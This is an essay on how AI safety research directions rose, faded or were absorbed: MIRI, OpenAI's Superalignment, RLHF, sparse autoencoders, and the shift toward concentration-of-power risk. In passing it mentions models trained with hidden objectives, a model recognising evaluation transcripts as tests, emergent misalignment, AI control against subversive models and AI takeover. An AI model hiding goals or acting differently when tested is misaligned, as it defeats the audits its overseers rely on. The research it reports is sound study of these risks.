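In 2013, MIRI cut back on public outreach to focus on mathematics, partly because other organisations had taken over much of its community-building. The field then had several years of stable support, and in 2016 MIRI published its best-known result, logical induction. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't describe someone who is unsure whether an unproved theorem is true. MIRI's algorithm assigns probabilities to such statements and improves them over time. No efficient strategy for betting against these probabilities can win unlimited money while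 risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, it cited an expert's favourable review of the algorithm.

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it had moved much of its effort to new research that combined theory with software engineering. It would keep most of the results secret, for fear of speeding up AI development. Two years later, it said its leaders no longer had enough hope in this work to make it their main focus. They seem to have stopped because of evidence that outsiders never saw, so another group could unknowingly repeat the failed approach.

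In January 2024, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that ChatGPT had made the public and governments more willing to listen. Its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI's reasons for the change were judgements about the time remaining and about politics, not findings about agent foundations itself.

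Funding does not explain this last change well. Donors in general may have lost interest in theory unrelated to language models, but MIRI received the largest gift in its history, about $15.6 million, in 2021. MIRI also had a new chief executive by 2024, but Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, had been pessimistic about its research for years before the appointment.

Agent foundations research lost its only large employer, MIRI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the second edition of an annual list of active research agendas, puts MIRI's agent foundations work in its "Graveyard", but adds that some of the team continue elsewhere. One of the small groups it lists, which tries to define terms such as "agency" mathematically, had two people and a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed. MIRI's whole budget had been about $7.5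 million a year.

Researchers still publish on agent foundations at about the old rate, so the direction survived in some form. But nobody can know what MIRI's team would have found with another six years together. It might have produced a second result as good as logical induction, or nothing that anyone building AI could use. Critics of high turnover and critics of wasted effort can therefore both cite MIRI, and we can't tell from its history which of them are right.

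### Superalignment at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a very large scale to work out how to align systems more capable than people. OpenAI set a four-year deadline.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. That amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company acquired more. If the total tripled, for example, the share would fall below 7%.

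The team published its main experiment, on scalable oversight, that December. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, which stood in for a human supervisor. When the team adjusted the training to reinforce GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the weak model. The method worked much less well for training GPT-4 to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

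This was a promising start with an obvious next problem, and it gave no reason to stop. Five months later Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised 20%. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would confirm or refute this.

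In November 2023, the team's co-leader, Sutskever, joined the board members who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but Altman returned within days. The conflict also left the team in a weak position to argue over chips. We can't separate its effects from those of the pressure to release products, but neither the conflict nor that pressure is evidence about the research.

The agenda outlasted the team. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a reader asked whether OpenAI had lost more than the team's name, since the team's leaders had left and no new work on an automated alignment researcher had appeared. One of the reviewers replied that different people in another OpenAI group were continuing relevant work, and that the agenda was still being pursued elsewhere. The review also names 14 people who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, who had led that other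 group.

A year later, Arb Research, the group behind the list, found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI. But Leike was leading a team at Anthropic, and by August 2026 the company's AI agents were carrying out limited alignment research, as in the experiment on ten faults in small models. That is close to the first step of the 2023 plan and came almost a year before the original deadline. The largest loss may have been trust, because a safety team that is offered a share of a company's computing power now has good reason to ask who will enforce the promise.

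### From reward modelling to ordinary engineering

Reward modelling had the opposite problem to Superalignment. It succeeded so completely that people stopped thinking of it as safety research.

A reward model is a program that learns to predict what people prefer. It gives each output a score, *r*, and people's choices between pairs of outputs determine how the scores should differ:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

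If output A scores one point more than output B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the main system to produce outputs with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and Leike's 2017 experiments with simulated systems were an early demonstration of it.

The results that brought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into general use were about usefulness as much as safety. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained in a similar way, came out that November. The number of preprints that mention RLHF or related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. This count includes preprints that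 mention direct preference optimisation, a newer method that learns from the same kind of preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

Developers adopted RLHF for both technical and commercial reasons, because it worked and made products that people wanted. Estimates of how many people do this kind of work full time range from 500 to more than 1,000 across the three editions of the annual list. Most of these people are in the teams at AI companies that turn a raw model into a product. The 2024 edition calls the work a "non-agenda".

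A method may get less scrutiny once it becomes routine, because the people who use it every day are paid to make it work and fewer people have a reason to ask where it will fail. This hasn't happened to RLHF on any large scale. Researchers have published long critiques of it, and its main weakness, that it rewards whatever convinces the evaluator, motivated much of the work on scalable oversight.

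A more awkward criticism is that RLHF made chatbots profitable sooner and so sped up the race that safety researchers feared. Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that this effect was small, because simpler training methods worked nearly as well at first and companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. That seems plausible, but Christiano is not a neutral judge because he helped invent the method.

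### Sparse autoencoders

The history of sparse autoencoders is the best example here of researchers changing direction because of a test. It begins with the difficulty of interpreting activations, the long list of numbers a language model uses internally to represent each piece of text. A single number in that list may respond to many unrelated things, such as legal language, Korean text and the colour red.

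A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite the list in more meaningful terms. It learns a large dictionary of features, each of which is a direction *d* in the space of activations. It then approximates the activations *x* as a sum of a few features, each with a strength *f* that is zero or more:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *b* is a constant. Training penalises two things, the error in this approximation and the total of the strengths:

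loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x̂ is the approximation and λ is the weight on the second penalty. A higher λ makes the network use fewer features for each piece of text, which makes each feature easier to interpret but the approximation less accurate. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one concept, such as deception, which they could then watch for.

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders grew quickly. In May 2024, Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from one of its Claude models. Strengthening one feature made the model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. In July, Google DeepMind released a large collection of sparse autoencoders that anyone could use.

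In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders and said it was giving research on them a lower priority. The team had tested whether autoencoders would help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. It compared classifiers built from a few autoencoder features with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the original activations. The probe did almost perfectly, and the autoencoder classifiers did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

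Another study that winter, co-written by two members of the team, compared the methods on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had argued that autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations into different features, so there may be no single correct set of features.

The DeepMind team had spent years on this research and published results that made its own work look less valuable, which is a good reason to believe them. But the test favoured the probe in one respect, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it looks for, and harmful requests are easy to label. Sparse autoencoders should be most useful for finding something nobody thought to look for. The same month, Anthropic described a game in which one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, and sparse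 autoencoders were among the tools that helped, though some teams could also search the training data.

DeepMind's team called sparse autoencoders useful for some purposes, but guessed that the field had invested too much in them. Other groups kept working on them, and Arb Research counted 44 outputs for the year to November 2025, more than in any other branch of interpretability. Some of these came out before the negative results, and others were probably nearly finished by then, so we can't tell from the count how many people read the results and carried on.

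The team lost little by changing direction. It kept its researchers and moved them towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a concrete safety problem and uses the simplest tool that works. It also kept its models and code available to others, and released a second large collection in December 2025. The question that sparse autoencoders were meant to answer is still open. In May 2026, Anthropic reported progress on it with a different technique, which turns activations into readable sentences. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the technique indicated that the model took 16–26% of benchmark transcripts to be tests, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

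### From extinction to concentration of power

Longtermists used to concentrate on preventing human extinction. Many now give more weight to the danger that a few people will use AI to take extreme and lasting power. That could permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing anyone, so this is a change within existential-risk work, not a move towards work on near-term harms.

In 2026 one longtermist, confused by the shift, asked colleagues what lay behind it and described their answers in a forum essay. The author had found little written argument for it apart from a paper by William MacAskill, and had a clear reason to doubt it. The effects of most actions fade over years or centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. Three changes in the world might nonetheless justify the new priority:

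- **Alignment looks more promising.** Language models understand human goals better than many people expected ten years ago, and more researchers now work on the problem.
- **AI has improved steadily and fairly fast.** Ambitious people have had time to notice how much power it could give them, but governments may not have time to adapt.
- **American government is in worse shape than expected.** The essay cites federal opposition to safety laws and less respect for the separation of powers.

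The author also listed causes that would explain the shift without justifying it. The struggle over OpenAI's board made the ambitions of AI's leaders more vivid, even to people who had always known they were likely. American politics had become more tribal. Warnings about concentration of power also appeal to allies who find extinction far-fetched, which gives campaigners a motive to emphasise that risk. The author now ranks risks other than extinction somewhat higher than before, but worries about having partly deferred to the general mood.

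MacAskill replied that the old ranking had rested on a mistake. He thinks humans would probably survive a takeover by AI, because keeping them alive would use a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so even a slight reason might be enough. He expects that civilisation, then run by AI, would still spread to the stars. He therefore puts the chance that an event by 2100 prevents this at under 1%, and the chance that one meaningfully changes how good the long-term future is at over 50%. Another commenter disagreed, saying there were compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result if AI disempowers humanity.

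MacAskill cited a survey he ran at a February 2026 meeting on existential security as evidence that priorities had changed. He asked people to rank nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person. Concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after human-level AI, ahead of biological risks. Only 16 people replied, and he warned that those who chose to respond might not represent even the meeting. The survey also can't show that priorities changed, because nobody seems to have asked a similar group the same question ten years earlier.

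MacAskill estimates that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities as work on concentration of power does. Moving 5% of the safety resources would increase the smaller field by half if the ratio is 10 to 1, and make it six times as large if the ratio is 100 to 1. A modest reallocation could therefore be worthwhile even to someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greater danger. Fashion and evidence about the world both seem to have contributed to the shift away from AI safety, and even the people who made that shift can't say how much each contributed.

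### 80,000 Hours

A shift in opinion has more practical effect when it reaches an organisation that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours is one such non-profit, and it has sent many people into AI safety. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, it made governance research its top recommendation in 2024, after four years of putting technical safety research first.

In March 2025 it went further and announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. It thought such AI might well arrive by 2030 and that too few people were working on the consequences. It kept its existing articles on other subjects, such as global health and factory farming, but planned to produce much less new material on them.

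Some effective altruists objected to 80,000 Hours focusing on AI because it had been many people's first contact with their movement. A student who wanted to do good but had no fixed idea how might once have ended up working on malaria or animal welfare, but would now hear mostly about AI. Others disliked relying so heavily on one forecast, or feared that readers would trust the advice less if the conclusion seemed fixed in advance. Some also worried that if AI progress slowed, 80,000 Hours could change its website in a month but could not quickly rebuild its knowledge of other fields or its reputation for weighing causes impartially.

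Its defenders could reply that it had ranked AI among the most pressing problems for years, so the announcement mostly made an existing preference explicit. Other groups, such as Probably Good, still advise on a wide range of causes. The reasoning also relied on timelines, which are a legitimate reason to change priorities but need revisiting as forecasts change.

80,000 Hours chose to concentrate on AI over other causes, and research on biased software was never a large part of what it recommended, so its decision is weak evidence that existential-risk and near-term AI work crowd each other out. Its advice may do more to increase turnover within AI safety. When one adviser changes its top recommendation, many newcomers change their plans in the same year, and trainees who followed the previous recommendation compete for jobs in a field that is no longer the favourite.

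### A record of openings and closures

The dataset of 323 events behind the genealogy, which was compiled without these six cases in mind, gives a less dramatic picture. It contains only 14 closures or changes of focus since 2005, involving ten organisations, and MIRI accounts for three of the 14. By contrast, it contains 24 foundings in 2024 and seven in 2025.

Only three of the 14 are closures: FTX's fund in 2022, and Superalignment and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. The institute's closure fits none of the usual explanations. According to its final statement, the university's philosophy faculty had barred it from raising funds or hiring since 2020, then declined to renew its staff's contracts. The other 11 are recorded as changes of focus, but they include Open Philanthropy's change of name and structure in 2025, after which it gave more to AI safety than ever.

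These totals probably understate how often organisations close, because new groups usually announce themselves but failed ones often just stop updating their websites. Most of the groups founded in 2024 had also had only about two years to fail. The dataset covers recent years more thoroughly than early ones, and a two-person group that opened and closed in 2011 would be easy to miss. The surge in foundings in 2024 is therefore partly due to better record-keeping.

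The author sorts research directions by three fates.

| Fate | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Interpretability, evaluations, AI control | New organisations and rapidly growing numbers of papers |
| Absorbed | Reward modelling, value learning | The work continued under other names or inside ordinary machine learning |
| Faded | Agent foundations, early work on humanity's long-term strategy | The main institutions closed or changed their mission |

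AI control is the attempt to get useful work safely out of a model that might be trying to subvert its overseers. Value learning is the study of how AI could infer what people want.

A research direction can be active without appearing in the recent events, because the dataset mostly records discrete occurrences such as a founding, a grant or a landmark paper, and routine research produces few of these. The last event for reward modelling is from 2017, but 1,777 preprints on it appeared in 2025. The only late event for agent foundations is MIRI's departure from it, though others continued to publish. Checking the events against preprints corrects some of these mistakes but can introduce new ones. For example, a preprint search finds little on agent foundations from before 2024, because few abstracts used that name.

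Whether a research direction has risen or declined also depends on how broadly one defines it. Interpretability as a whole has risen throughout, even while one of its leading teams turned away from its most popular method.

### Three editions of one list

The annual reviews of technical AI safety come closer to measuring turnover, because similar teams surveyed the same field in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first edition's main author wrote that, except for very broad agendas, the field's active agendas had changed completely over the previous five years, and suspected that only a couple of the 2023 agendas would survive to 2028. The three editions' estimates of full-time researchers suggest slower change since 2023.

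| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | No separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| How structure develops during training | 10 | 10 or more | 10–50 |
| Natural abstractions: whether different minds form the same concepts | 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | No estimate | No public output | 10–100 |
| A fully mathematical goal for AI (QACI) | 3 | 1–10 | No public output |
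| Experiments on language models interacting | 4 | Inactive | Not listed |
| Emergent misalignment | Not listed | Not listed | 10–50 |

Most of the agendas that disappeared were small. When four people run experiments on how language models interact, the agenda can end because someone takes a new job or a grant expires. Natural abstractions, however, has lasted through all three editions with only a few researchers.

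The fourth row shows that an idea can spread even when the named project behind it disappears. In 2023, the list credited Anthropic with trying to make models reason in plain English so that people could check the reasoning. By the next edition, this project had no public output, and someone counting project names would have concluded that the work had ended. But in 2025, Arb Research listed 17 outputs from several companies on monitoring models' written reasoning. By then, models that reason at length before answering had become common, which gave researchers much more to monitor.

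Emergent misalignment is a new research topic. Researchers found that training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in general. Arb Research counted 17 outputs on the topic within about a year. People moved to it because of a surprising experimental result, which is how research priorities ought to change.

The editions are not strictly comparable. They contain about 200, 300 and 800 links, and the reviewers attribute the increase to both the field's growth and a more thorough search. They estimate that the field grew only about 20% a year, so most of the extra links in 2025 must come from the search. They also reorganised the list by type of solution rather than by who leads each agenda, which removed some entries even though nobody had stopped work. The reviewers spent only an hour or two on each entry and used public information,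 so a group working quietly on a six-year problem might have looked inactive.
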